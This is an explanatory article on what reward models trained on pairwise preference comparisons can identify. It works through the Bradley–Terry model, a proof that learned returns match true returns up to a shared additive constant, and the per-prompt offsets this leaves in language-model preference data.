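# When reward models learned from preference comparisons recover the true ordering of trajectories up to an additive constant

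## How a reward function is learned from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect as much numerical reward as it can. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that reward as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. One solution is to show people two examples of behaviour at a time, ask which is better, and fit a function to their answers. The fitted function, often a neural network, is called a reward model. The agent trains against it in place of the true reward, the unknown quantity that people's answers presumably reflect. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes this as the standard approach to aligning language models with human preferences.

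A comparison records only which of two behaviours the judge prefers, not how good either one is or by how much one beats the other. Yet under some fairly demanding conditions, every reward model that fits the comparisons as well as possible gives each compared behaviour its true total reward plus a constant. The constant is the same for all of them, so the model ranks them in the correct order.

### Trajectories and returns

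A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver with two routes to the same destination. Each stretch of road is a state, and choosing the next stretch is an action. The short route through the city centre takes 1.8 units of time and the motorway takes 2.1. If the driver cares only about time, the reward for each stretch is minus the time it takes.

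Suppose the city route has three stretches, with rewards of −0.5, −0.7 and −0.6, and the motorway route has two, with rewards of −0.9 and −1.2. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, so the city route has a return of −1.8 and the motorway route −2.1. The return gap is 0.3 in favour of the city. A reward model also assigns a number to each step, and the sum of those numbers is the trajectory's learned return. With language models, a response to a prompt counts as one trajectory, and the reward model usually gives it a single score.

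### The Bradley–Terry model

Fitting a reward model takes an assumption about how returns lead to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring trajectory A to trajectory B depends only on their return gap:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(G(A) − G(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

G(A) is the return of A, and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the gap between the two returns is zero. The gap for the two routes is 0.3, and σ(0.3) is about 0.574, so such a judge would pick the city route about 57 times in 100. Gaps of 1 and 3 would give probabilities of 0.731 and 0.953.

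The inverse of the logistic function is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where log is the natural logarithm. A probability of 0.574 means odds of 0.574 to 0.426, or about 1.35 to 1, and the logarithm of 1.35 is about 0.3, the original return gap. So the exact probability determines the exact gap.

Statisticians often write the model with a positive strength for each item, where the probability that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. The logarithm of the strength corresponds to the return here. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) present both versions in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*.

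The assumption is restrictive. Four items make six pairs, so a model with no structure would need six separate probabilities, while Bradley–Terry needs only three free numbers. It therefore requires odds to multiply along a chain. If the odds are 1.35 to 1 for the city over the motorway and 2 to 1 for the motorway over a ring road, they must be 2.7 to 1 for the city over the ring road. People's choices may not follow this rule. Looking back in *Paired Comparisons* (1982), the statistician Ralph Bradley reported that the model usually fitted his data from food and consumer tests, and that where it failed, one or more of the items often had some characteristic that the others lacked. That is encouraging, though a food sample is simpler to judge than a long piece of text.

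### Labels and the cross-entropy loss

Each record in a preference dataset consists of two trajectories, A and B, and a label y between 0 and 1. A binary label records only which trajectory the judge chose, with y = 1 for A and y = 0 for B. A soft label gives the exact probability or strength of the preference for A. For the two routes, the soft label is 0.574, while a single binary label is either 1 or 0 and doesn't show how large the gap between the routes is.

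The reward model makes its own prediction p by putting its learned returns into the Bradley–Terry formula. The cross-entropy loss for the record is then

−[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the average loss over all records as low as possible. With binary labels this amounts to maximising the likelihood, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out: the best reward function is the one under which the recorded choices were most probable.

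Some numbers for the two routes show how the loss behaves under each kind of label.

| Learned gap, city minus motorway | Predicted probability p | Loss with soft label 0.574 | Loss with binary label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.426 | 0.727 | 0.854 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.3 | 0.574 | 0.682 | 0.554 |
| 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.739 | 0.313 |

With the soft label, the loss is lowest at the true gap of 0.3, but it stays above zero there because the choice is still uncertain. With one binary label, the loss keeps falling as the learned gap grows. If many judges compare the same two routes, however, the average of their binary labels, which is the share who choose the city, approaches the soft label of 0.574.

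In practice, most labels are closer to binary. Christiano's team showed pairs of one- to two-second video clips to people, who took three to five seconds on average to answer. The team recorded a clear choice as 1 or 0 and a tie as 0.5, and left out pairs that the judge could not compare. A 0.5 in their data therefore means one person called the clips equally good, which is weaker evidence than a measured probability of one half.

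Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues want real soft labels. They use the Bradley–Terry formula as a fixed scale for how much better one trajectory is than another, rather than treating the label as the probability that a trajectory is chosen. Such labels are easy to compute in a simulation with a known reward. For human judges, they suggest approximating the labels by asking for a rating of each trajectory and putting the ratings into the formula. Ratings of 4 and 3 would give a label of 0.731. This label is correct only if one point on the rating scale is worth exactly one unit of return, which seems a strong assumption.

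### What comparisons can identify

A quantity is identifiable if an unlimited supply of data would fix its value. Often data narrow the possibilities without leaving just one, and the quantity is then only partially identifiable. Returns learned from comparisons are a case of this, for a reason that takes one line. Add any number C to every return, and

σ((G(A) + C) − (G(B) + C)) = σ(G(A) − G(B)).

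A reward model that gives the routes returns of −1.8 and −2.1 makes the same prediction as one that gives them 8.2 and 7.9. The two models have the same loss on any set of labels, so collecting more labels will not help to choose between them. At best, the comparison probabilities alone determine the returns up to one shared additive constant.

Researchers set the constant by convention. In the older notation, it is a common multiplier on all the strengths, and Bradley and Milton Terry removed it by requiring the strengths to sum to 1. Christiano and colleagues shifted their learned rewards to an average of zero because their position was "underdetermined".

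The constant is added to the return of each whole trajectory. Adding 1 to the reward of every step instead would add 3 to the return of the city route and only 2 to that of the motorway, which would widen the gap from 0.3 to 1.3. When all trajectories have the same length, adding a constant to every step also changes every return by the same amount. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* assumes equal length for the two items in each comparison.

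The ambiguity can easily be greater than this. Bradley–Terry as written above fixes how noisy the judge is. If the noise is unknown, a large reward gap with a careless judge can produce the same probabilities as a small gap with a careful one. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves, for a related model with adjustable noise, that comparisons determine neither the level nor the scale of the rewards. For language models, judges normally compare two responses to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that any function of the prompt can then be added to the scores without changing the probabilities, which amounts to adding a separate constant for each prompt.

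### Order, gaps and step rewards

"Recovering the true reward" can mean at least three things, and they differ in strength. The weakest is recovering the order: the learned returns rank the trajectories correctly. A stronger result is recovering the return gaps, so that learned and true returns differ by a shift and nothing else. The strongest is recovering the reward at each individual step. For the two routes:

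| | City, by step | City, return | Motorway, by step | Motorway, return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −0.5, −0.7, −0.6 | −1.8 | −0.9, −1.2 | −2.1 | 0.3 |
| Learned, right order only | 1, 1, 2 | 4.0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Learned, right gap | 3, 3, 2.2 | 8.2 | 4, 3.9 | 7.9 | 0.3 |
| Learned, right steps | −0.5, −0.7, −0.6 | −1.8 | −0.9, −1.2 | −2.1 | 0.3 |

The reward model that gets only the order right would predict that 95 of 100 judges choose the city, when the true figure is 57. The model that also gets the gap right predicts 57, even though its rewards for single stretches of road are nothing like the driver's.

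What can be recovered depends on the data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what different kinds of comparison leave undetermined, even with unlimited data. They found that a judge who never makes mistakes is less informative than one whose mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model. A perfect judge, like the simulated one in some of the 2017 experiments, always picks the trajectory with the higher return, whether the gap is 0.3 or 30, so the comparisons reveal only the order. A Bradley–Terry judge errs more often when the gap is small, so the frequency of errors also reveals the size of the gap. This advantage depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form, and Skalse's team stress that many other kinds of noise would not provide it.

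Even exact preference probabilities for every pair of possible complete trajectories don't determine the reward of each step. Reward can be added at earlier steps and subtracted at later ones without affecting these probabilities, as long as every complete trajectory's return changes by the same amount. Comparisons between fragments of trajectories can remove this ambiguity. If they include a comparison of each possible single step with an empty trajectory, whose return is zero under any reward function, they determine every step's reward exactly, without even an unknown additive constant. However, asking a judge to compare a step with an empty trajectory is rather artificial.

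### The result and where it comes from

Bradley and Terry published their model in 1952. Bradley had come to the subject through taste and smell tests, where there is no natural measuring scale and judges tire if they have to consider many samples at once. In one of the paper's examples, two tasters compare roast pork from pigs on different diets. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already proposed the same model in the late 1920s for rating chess players. Christiano's team brought it into deep reinforcement learning, where the items are clips of behaviour and the rewards come from a neural network. The loss described above comes from their paper, though they modified it in use, for instance by allowing for a 10% chance that the judge answers at random.

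Another classical result, listed in *ResponseRank* (2025), is that comparisons determine the strengths of a fixed, finite set of items up to a constant, provided that the comparisons connect the items in a suitable way. Holgado-Sánchez's team state a version for trajectories and parametrised reward models. They learn a separate reward for each of several human values, such as saving time and saving fuel, and need the differences in return between trajectories to be right so that the weighted sum of these rewards ranks trajectories correctly.

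Their result has four conditions, one of which is implicit in how they set up the problem:

- Every label is exact, meaning that it is the soft label that the true returns give under the Bradley–Terry formula.
- A chain of comparisons links any two trajectories in the dataset, if no direct comparison does.
- Some setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces the true reward.
- Training has reached a global minimiser, a setting at which the loss is as low as the model class allows.

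If all four hold, the learned return of every trajectory in the dataset equals its true return plus the same constant C, so the learned order is the true order. After the result, the paper refers to a "constant factor", but in both the statement and the proof the constant is added, not multiplied.

The second condition can hold even if some pairs are never compared directly. Bradley reprints a taste test of four versions of a product in which nobody compared version 3 with version 4. Judges had compared each of them with versions 1 and 2, and the fitted strengths of 0.229 and 0.143 imply that version 3 would beat version 4 about 62% of the time. This figure is an estimate because the strengths were fitted to 372 binary choices, whereas exact labels would give the missing probability exactly. If a trajectory appears in no comparison at all, the result places no limit on the return that the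 reward model gives it.

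## Why the minimum of the loss fixes returns up to one constant

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues state their result for a finite dataset of records (τ, τ′, y), where τ and τ′ are two trajectories and y is the label. Write G(τ) for the true return of τ and Ĝ(τ) for its learned return. Under the four conditions already listed (exact labels y = σ(G(τ) − G(τ′)), linked comparisons, a realisable true reward, meaning one that the model class can represent, and a global minimiser), there is one number C such that

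Ĝ(τ) = G(τ) + C

for every trajectory τ in the dataset.

The paper's own short proof starts with the assertion that every predicted probability equals its label when the loss is at its minimum. This is correct, but it needs an argument because it depends on three of the four conditions. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* contains one, which starts by splitting the loss into two parts.

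### The lowest possible loss

Take a single record with label y and predicted probability p. Its cross-entropy loss is

−[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] = H(y) + KL(y‖p)

where

H(y) = −[ y log y + (1 − y) log(1 − y) ]

KL(y‖p) = y log(y / p) + (1 − y) log((1 − y) / (1 − p)).

H(y) is the entropy of the label, which measures how uncertain the choice is. It doesn't depend on p, so training can't change it. KL(y‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction is from the label. For the two driving routes, the label is 0.574 and its entropy is 0.682. A reward model that puts the gap at 1.0 instead of 0.3 has a loss of 0.739, and the extra 0.057 is the divergence.

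The divergence is never negative. This follows from the inequality log x ≤ x − 1, in which the two sides are equal only at x = 1. Applying it to both logarithms gives

−KL(y‖p) = y log(p / y) + (1 − y) log((1 − p) / (1 − y)) ≤ (p − y) + (y − p) = 0.

Equality requires p / y = 1, so the divergence is zero only when the prediction equals the label.

Averaged over the dataset, the loss of any reward model is at least the average entropy of the labels, which depends only on the data. The parameter setting that produces the true reward predicts every label exactly, so all its divergences are zero and its loss equals this lower bound. A minimum therefore exists, which the conditions don't state separately.

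Any other global minimiser has the same loss, so its average divergence is also zero. Divergences are non-negative, so their average is zero only if each one is zero. Every global minimiser therefore predicts every label exactly.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* proves this for a probability distribution over comparisons. Its conclusion holds for "almost every" comparison, because a set of comparisons with probability zero doesn't affect the average. In a finite dataset it holds for every comparison, because each record has positive weight in the loss. If the labels are exact, comparing one pair a thousand times and another only once doesn't move the minimum.

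### From probabilities to a shared constant

An exact probability determines an exact gap, because the logistic function is one-to-one. A reward model that predicts every label exactly therefore satisfies

Ĝ(τ) − Ĝ(τ′) = G(τ) − G(τ′)

for every pair in the dataset. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) uses the same property to show that the choice probabilities for all pairs of state sequences determine the return function up to an additive constant. Having the probability for every pair is a much stronger requirement than having a chain between any two trajectories, and the chain turns out to be enough.

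To see why, rearrange the equation:

Ĝ(τ) − G(τ) = Ĝ(τ′) − G(τ′).

A trajectory's offset is its learned return minus its true return. The equation shows that two directly compared trajectories have the same offset. If τ₁ is compared with τ₂, and τ₂ with τ₃, then all three have the same offset, and the same holds for longer chains of comparisons. Since a chain links any two trajectories in the dataset, they all have the same offset, which is C.

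Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues reach the same point by a slightly different calculation. They solve for the true return and get G(τ) = Ĝ(τ) + c(τ, τ′), where

c(τ, τ′) = log[ (e^G(τ) + e^G(τ′)) / (e^Ĝ(τ) + e^Ĝ(τ′)) ].

Swapping τ and τ′ leaves c unchanged, so the learned returns of both trajectories in a pair differ from their true returns by the same amount. By induction, this difference is the same for every trajectory in the chain. The constant has the opposite sign to the C in their statement because it is now on the side of the learned return, but this does not affect the result.

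The argument along chains also has a matrix form, common in the statistical literature. Put the offsets into a vector e and add up the squared differences (e(τ) − e(τ′))² over all compared pairs. The sum equals eᵀLe, where L is the Laplacian of the comparison graph. Each diagonal entry of L is the number of pairs that trajectory belongs to, and each off-diagonal entry is −1 if the two trajectories were compared and 0 otherwise. When the gaps are exact, the sum is zero. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes that the Laplacian of a connected graph has only one zero eigenvalue, and that its eigenvectors have all their entries equal. So the only error that can remain is the same shift for every trajectory.

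### Four trajectories

Suppose that trajectories A, B, C and D have true returns of 2, 0.5, 1 and −1. The dataset holds three comparisons with exact labels, rounded here to three decimals:

| Comparison | Label | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.818 | 1.5 |
| B over C | 0.378 | −0.5 |
| C over D | 0.881 | 2.0 |

We can recover the returns by setting A to 0. The log-odds of A over B are 1.5, so B is −1.5. B is 0.5 below C, so C is −1, and D is 2 below C, so D is −3.

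| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True return | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Recovered return | 0 | −1.5 | −1 | −3 |
| Recovered minus true | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The shared constant is −2. The model recovers the correct order, A, C, B, D, and also predicts comparisons that nobody made. Its return for A is 3 higher than its return for D, so it predicts that a judge will prefer A with probability 0.953, the same probability that the true returns give.

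Setting A to 0 was a free choice. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) also mentions the convention that all the values sum to zero. Here, that would give returns of 1.375, −0.125, 0.375 and −1.625 and a shared constant of −0.625.

The loss at this solution is the average entropy of the three labels, about 0.501. A reward model that scores the trajectories by rank, with 3 for A, 2 for C, 1 for B and 0 for D, orders all four correctly. But its loss is 0.516, because it makes A beat B by 2 instead of 1.5 and C beat B by 1 instead of 0.5. With exact soft labels, a correct ranking alone therefore does not minimise the loss. The difference of 0.015 is small, however, and someone could easily stop training before removing it.

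### Where the conditions enter

Exact labels matter most when log-odds are converted into return gaps. Suppose the label for B over C is 0.5 instead of the exact 0.378. The reward model can still fit all three labels perfectly, but it now gives A, B, C and D returns of 0, −1.5, −1.5 and −3.5. The offsets of A and B are still −2, but those of C and D are −2.5. One wrong label has shifted every trajectory after it in the chain, and the model no longer ranks C above B. The loss still reaches its minimum, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the labels are right.

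The proof uses realisability and a global minimiser only to show that the loss reaches its floor, which is the average entropy of the labels. Anyone with soft labels can check this directly by comparing that entropy with the training loss. If the two are equal, every prediction matches its label, and there is no need to prove separately that the model class contains the true reward or that training found the best parameters. If the loss stays above the floor, the model class may be too small, training may have stopped too early, or the labels may contradict one another, and the loss alone isn't enough to tell which.

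The proof also requires slightly less than full realisability. The model class only has to contain some function with the correct gaps in return between the compared trajectories. In the example, a class that always gives A a return of 0 excludes the true reward, but it is sufficient because it contains the recovered solution.

The class of functions the model can represent must include one that fits the preferences. One corollary in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* assumes that some score function fits them, and its proof implicitly assumes that a parameter setting achieves the fit. The next corollary states this second assumption explicitly. The assumption can fail when a network's output is bounded. In one simulation by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, where a firefighter decides how to act in a burning building, the network's output for each step lies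 between −1 and 1. The true rewards lie in the same range, so the limit does no harm. If they ran from −2 to 2, the network could not reproduce a gap of 4 between two one-step trajectories, however long it trained.

The argument uses the chain of comparisons only in its last step, to make the offsets equal across the whole dataset. Without it, groups of trajectories that no comparisons link can each have their own constant. Needing this chain is a serious restriction for language models. *ResponseRank* points out that the classical results concern repeated comparisons among a fixed set of items, whereas the items in language-model training are typically unique pairs of a prompt and a response.

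The proof works for any function that assigns a number to each trajectory, because it doesn't require the return to be a sum of rewards over steps. It therefore also applies to a reward model that gives a whole response a single score.

### Two conditions that the proposition leaves unstated

The proposition uses the logistic function both to generate the labels and to train the reward model, so it assumes that the link function, which maps return gaps to probabilities, is known. In a simulation it is known because the experimenter chooses it. With human judges it has to be guessed, and a wrong guess can distort the learned returns in ways other than rescaling them.

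Fang and colleagues list several alternatives to Bradley–Terry, including the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve. Suppose judges follow this model with the standard normal curve, and take four new trajectories P, Q, S and T. In true return, P is 1 above Q, Q is 1 above S, and T is 1.9 above S, so P is better than T by 0.1. The exact choice probabilities for these three comparisons are 0.841, 0.841 and 0.971.

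A reward model that assumes the logistic curve converts these probabilities into gaps of about 1.67, 1.67 and 3.52. This puts P 3.34 above S and T 3.52 above S, so the model ranks T above P. Every direct comparison has the correct winner and the loss is at its minimum, but P and T, which were compared only indirectly, are in the wrong order. The logistic curve exaggerates the large gap more than the two small ones, so the small gaps add up to less than the large one. Direct comparisons are safer because any increasing link function that equals one half at a zero gap gives the right winner.

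An error in the scale alone is milder. If the true probabilities are σ(gap / 2), the reward model halves every gap but keeps the order. Pairwise comparisons can't reveal such an error, but other kinds of data can. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* treats the quality of a response as normally distributed and adds two anchors, which are the probabilities that the quality exceeds each of two known thresholds. If it exceeds 0 with probability 0.841 and 1 with probability 0.5, its mean and standard deviation must both be 1. In that model, two anchor probabilities fix both the scale and the level of the rewards, leaving no unknown additive constant. This requires a second kind of label, and judges presumably find it harder to say whether a response passes a fixed standard than to pick the better of two.

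The proposition also requires every return to be finite, so that every label lies strictly between 0 and 1. No finite difference between returns can produce a label of exactly 0 or 1, because the log-odds would be infinite. The proposition therefore doesn't cover ordinary binary labels, for which *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) cites a stronger condition on the pattern of wins.

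Rounding can turn a soft label into a binary one. A return gap of 8 gives a label of 0.9997, which becomes 1 at three decimals. Double-precision arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits, rounds the label to exactly 1 once the gap passes roughly 37. The firefighter simulation has trajectories of 50 steps with rewards between −1 and 1, so a gap of 100 is possible, though most gaps in the data are probably much smaller. Storing the log-odds instead of the probability would avoid the problem.

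### Many minimisers with the same gaps

The loss of a neural network usually has many minimisers, although the proposition writes the trained parameters as if there were only one. Swapping two units in the same hidden layer, along with their connections, gives a new parameter setting that computes the same function. Other settings compute different functions but predict the same probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, notes more generally that comparisons identify only the directions in parameter space that change reward differences.

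The result still holds, because the proof applies to every global minimiser separately, each with its own constant. One training run might end with a constant of −2 and another with 8, and their returns on the compared trajectories would then differ by exactly 10. Conversely, if a parameter setting gives each compared trajectory its true return plus a common constant, it predicts every label exactly and its loss is the minimum possible. Under the four conditions, then, the global minimisers are exactly the settings with the correct gaps between returns.

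Two minimisers can still assign very different rewards to single steps. Suppose trajectory A has two steps, with true rewards of 1.5 and 0.5. Learned rewards of −3 and 3 for these steps give A a return of 0, as in the recovered solution.

Changes of this kind can follow a pattern called potential shaping. It assigns a number, the potential, to every state, and adds to each step's reward the potential of the next state minus that of the current state. When we sum the rewards along a trajectory, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, so the sum changes only by the last potential minus the first. In the example, potentials of 2 at the start, −2.5 in the middle and 0 at the end change the first reward by −4.5 and the second by 2.5, for a total of −2.

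Potential shaping changes every return by −k if every trajectory starts in a state with potential k and ends in one with potential 0. Even exact comparisons of all complete trajectories can't distinguish the shaped reward from the original. Skalse and colleagues call this k-initial potential shaping and prove that such comparisons leave no other freedom in the reward function, apart from the rewards of steps that no trajectory can reach. A finite dataset generally leaves more freedom, since two reward functions can agree on every trajectory in the data and differ elsewhere.

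A small model class can instead leave only one solution. Suppose the reward must be a fixed multiple w of travel time. The city route takes 1.8 units of time and the motorway 2.1, so a return gap of 0.3 in favour of the city requires w = −1. Both returns are then exactly right, so the constant is zero. No other reward in the class shifts both returns by the same amount.

### How few comparisons are enough

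The example needed three comparisons for four trajectories. In general, n − 1 exact comparisons are enough for n trajectories if the comparisons form a tree, a graph that connects every trajectory and has no loops. If we set one trajectory's return to 0 and work outwards from it, each comparison gives the return of one new trajectory.

Linking all n trajectories takes at least n − 1 comparisons, because the trajectories start as n separate groups and each comparison merges at most two groups into one. This minimum equals the number of free parameters that Fang and colleagues count in the Bradley–Terry model.

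For large datasets, a tree requires far fewer comparisons than comparing every pair. In the firefighter simulation, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues drew 10,000 comparisons from a pool of 9,000 trajectories, choosing the pairs so that a chain ran through all the training batches. A tree over the whole pool requires 8,999 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take about 40.5 million. In their route-choice simulation on a map of Shanghai, they used 7,000 comparisons over 2,500 trajectories, where a tree requires 2,499.

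With exact labels, the shape of the tree makes no difference, so comparing every trajectory with one central trajectory works as well as arranging them in a line. With small errors in the labels, the shape matters because the errors add up along a path. Rounding the labels in the four-trajectory example to three decimals gives B, C and D returns of −1.503, −1.005 and −3.007 instead of −1.5, −1 and −3. The error is tiny after three links, but it can become much larger over the 8,999 links in a line of 9,000 trajectories.

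A bad label also can't be detected when the comparisons form a tree, since some set of returns fits any labels strictly between 0 and 1. Extra comparisons provide a check. The fourth comparison, A over C, is redundant when everything is exact, but it may reveal an error when something isn't. Its exact label is 0.731, with log-odds of 1. Going round the loop from A to B, from B to C and back to A, the log-odds are 1.5, −0.5 and −1, which sum to zero, as differences between fixed returns must. With the faulty label of 0.5 for B over C, the sum is 0.5. No reward function can then match all the labels, and the lowest possible loss is above their average entropy.

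## What happens when some trajectories are never linked

Even exact labels can't rank two trajectories unless a chain of comparisons joins them. Without such chains, a dataset splits into components, which are maximal sets of linked trajectories. The proof still works inside each component, so all its trajectories have the same offset. But no equation relates the offsets of different components, so with k components the data leave k separate constants:

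Ĝ(τ) = G(τ) + Cⱼ for every trajectory τ in component j.

Adding a different constant to the rewards in each component doesn't change the loss. The learned order is therefore correct within each component, but the order between components depends on those constants, which the data don't determine. In the matrix form of the argument, the Laplacian now has k zero eigenvalues instead of one. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* likewise says that no amount of data will settle the ranking between items in separate groups.

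### Deleting one comparison

Take the four trajectories again and delete the comparison of B with C. The labels for A over B (0.818) and C over D (0.881) remain, and the components are {A, B} and {C, D}. Here are two of the many solutions:

| | A | B | C | D | Constants | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True return | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | | |
| Solution 1 | 0 | −1.5 | −1 | −3 | −2 and −2 | 0.420 |
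| Solution 2 | 0 | −1.5 | 3 | 1 | −2 and 2 | 0.420 |

Both solutions reproduce both labels exactly, so both reach the minimum loss. But solution 1 ranks A above D, giving a probability of 0.953 that a judge will choose A, while solution 2 ranks D above A, giving a probability of 0.269.

The data still rule out one of the six orders that keep A above B and C above D. C and D are 2 apart and A and B are only 1.5 apart, so C and D can't both lie between A and B. The other five orders are all possible.

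### Bridging comparisons

One exact comparison between the two components is enough to make their additive constants equal, and it doesn't have to be the one we deleted. For example, the label for A over D is 0.953, which has log-odds of 3, and the learned scores of A and D differ by 3 only if the constants are equal.

With k components, k − 1 bridging comparisons are enough if they link all the components. The argument is the same as for a tree of trajectories, with each component as a single point. Two bridges between the same pair of components don't help to link a third.

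If the labels are slightly wrong, the choice of bridge matters, because an error in the bridge's label shifts a whole component. A label that is 0.01 too low changes the gap by about 0.20 if the bridge is A–D, but by only 0.04 if it is B–C, because log-odds change much faster near a probability of 1 than near one half. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) reach a similar conclusion from their error bounds for neural reward models, and recommend comparing items whose rewards are fairly close.

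### How many random pairs link everything

Choosing pairs at random is a wasteful way to link a pool of trajectories. With n trajectories, one random pair misses a given trajectory with probability 1 − 2/n, and m random pairs all miss it with probability of about e^(−2m/n). The expected number of trajectories in no comparison is therefore

n e^(−2m/n),

which falls to 1 when m = (n/2) ln n. For 9,000 trajectories this is about 41,000 pairs, against 8,999 for a tree.

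Uncompared trajectories are usually the last obstacle to connecting the graph. With 41,000 compared pairs, one trajectory on average is still uncompared, while the expected number of trajectory pairs linked only to each other is about 0.0005. The graph is therefore connected only about 37% of the time. Raising that to 95% takes about 54,000 pairs.

The firefighter simulation of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues had 10,000 comparisons for its 9,000 trajectories. If the team had drawn the pairs at random, about 975 trajectories, roughly a tenth, would have appeared in no comparison. Most of the others would have formed one component of about 7,600, and about 390 would have been in 160 small components. In their route-choice data, 7,000 random comparisons over 2,500 trajectories would have left only about nine uncompared. The team avoided the problem in both cases with the chain they built into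 the data.

### Language models

Missing links are a normal part of how preference data for language models is collected. Sun and colleagues point out that N responses typically come with only N/2 comparisons, because each response appears in just one, so the comparison graph is a collection of separate pairs. They contrast this with public leaderboards, where people compare whole language models. One leaderboard had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, or about 26,000 per model.

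*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) uses a dataset of 170,000 dialogues, each ending in one pair of responses. If no two dialogues share a prompt, there are 170,000 components, and linking them would take 169,999 more comparisons. A judge would have to decide, for instance, whether an answer about astrophysics is better than relationship advice.

Collecting more responses to each prompt can link all the responses to that prompt, but not responses to different prompts. Even with exact labels, the learned score of response y to prompt x is at best r(x, y) + f(x), where r is the true reward and f is an arbitrary function of the prompt.

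Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Their first lemma is the familiar fact that equivalent reward functions give the same preference probabilities. The second is that they also have the same optimal policy, where a policy is a language model's probabilities of giving each response.

### Why the offsets cancel in training

The second lemma concerns the common training objective of maximizing average reward while keeping the policy close to a reference model. The policy doesn't affect which prompts appear, so adding f(x) to the reward adds the same amount to the objective for every policy.

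The formula for the optimal policy gives the same result. The probability of response y is proportional to

π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β),

where π_ref is the reference model and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. Suppose a prompt has two responses with rewards of 1 and 0, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and β is 1. The optimal policy chooses the better response with probability 0.731. Adding 5 to both rewards multiplies both weights by e⁵, so the probabilities don't change.

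Direct Preference Optimization trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its implied reward is β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), where π is the trained policy. Rafailov's team prove that, under mild assumptions, every class of equivalent rewards contains a function of this form, the one for which the weights above sum to 1. In the example, rewards of 1 and 0 become 0.38 and −0.62, and so do rewards of 6 and 5. The implied reward therefore can't show whether a prompt's responses are generally good or bad.

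Large offsets can still make updates noisy during training. If every response to a prompt scores around 100, an update based on one sampled response is large whether that response was good or bad. Subtracting a baseline solves this. *AffectOmni* (2026), which trains models to reason about emotions in social and artistic scenes, uses the average reward of the candidates for the same prompt as the baseline. Scores of 102, 101 and 97 become 2, 1 and −3, which removes any offset for the prompt.

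### What sets the offsets

A trained reward model has some particular offset for every prompt, even though people's preferences between responses to the same prompt don't determine it. Suppose the score is w·q(y) + v·t(x), where q measures a feature of the response y and t a feature of the prompt x. The second term cancels in every comparison within a prompt, so the gradient of the loss with respect to v is zero. Training therefore leaves v at its initial value, unless there is weight decay, which shrinks parameters at each step and would gradually bring v to zero.

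A reward network uses the same parameters to process the prompt and the response, so learning which of two responses is better also changes the average score it gives to responses to other prompts. If judges penalise factual errors, for example, the network may learn to give low scores to all responses to a hard question. Those scores may well be correct, but they rely on generalisation through shared features rather than on comparisons that link responses to different prompts.

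Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts instead of within them. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses rated by people, the share was between 0.34 and 0.64 for six reward models and about zero for the human ratings. Three of the models had learned from pairwise preferences and three from ratings, so training on ratings evidently doesn't guarantee the right amount of variation between prompts.

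The offsets do, however, carry some information. On the older HelpSteer dataset, where ratings do differ between prompts, the models' average scores for prompts correlated with the average human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58. When a fixed instruction replaced the prompt, the correlations fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. The models apparently need to see the prompt to get the offsets even partly right.

### Where the offsets matter

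An offset for each prompt never affects the choice between responses to that prompt, but it can affect any decision that pools responses to different prompts. Suppose two responses to prompt P have true rewards of 3 and 2.5, and two responses to prompt Q have true rewards of 1.5 and 0.5. The best two to keep for a training set are both responses to P, with an average true reward of 2.75. If the reward model adds 3 to every score for Q, the two highest-scoring responses are instead both responses to Q, with an average true reward of 1. Keeping every response that scores above 3.2 would also select only the responses to Q.

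Average scores can be used to compare two policies if both answer the same prompts equally often, because the offsets cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. They don't cancel if the mix of prompts changes. Suppose responses to coding prompts average 5 and responses to medical prompts average 1 because of their offsets. Moving from equal numbers of each to 70% coding raises the overall average from 3 to 3.8, even if no response has improved.

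Most tests of reward models can't detect these errors. RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, compares responses to the same prompt. The accuracy measure in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* also compares responses from the same context.

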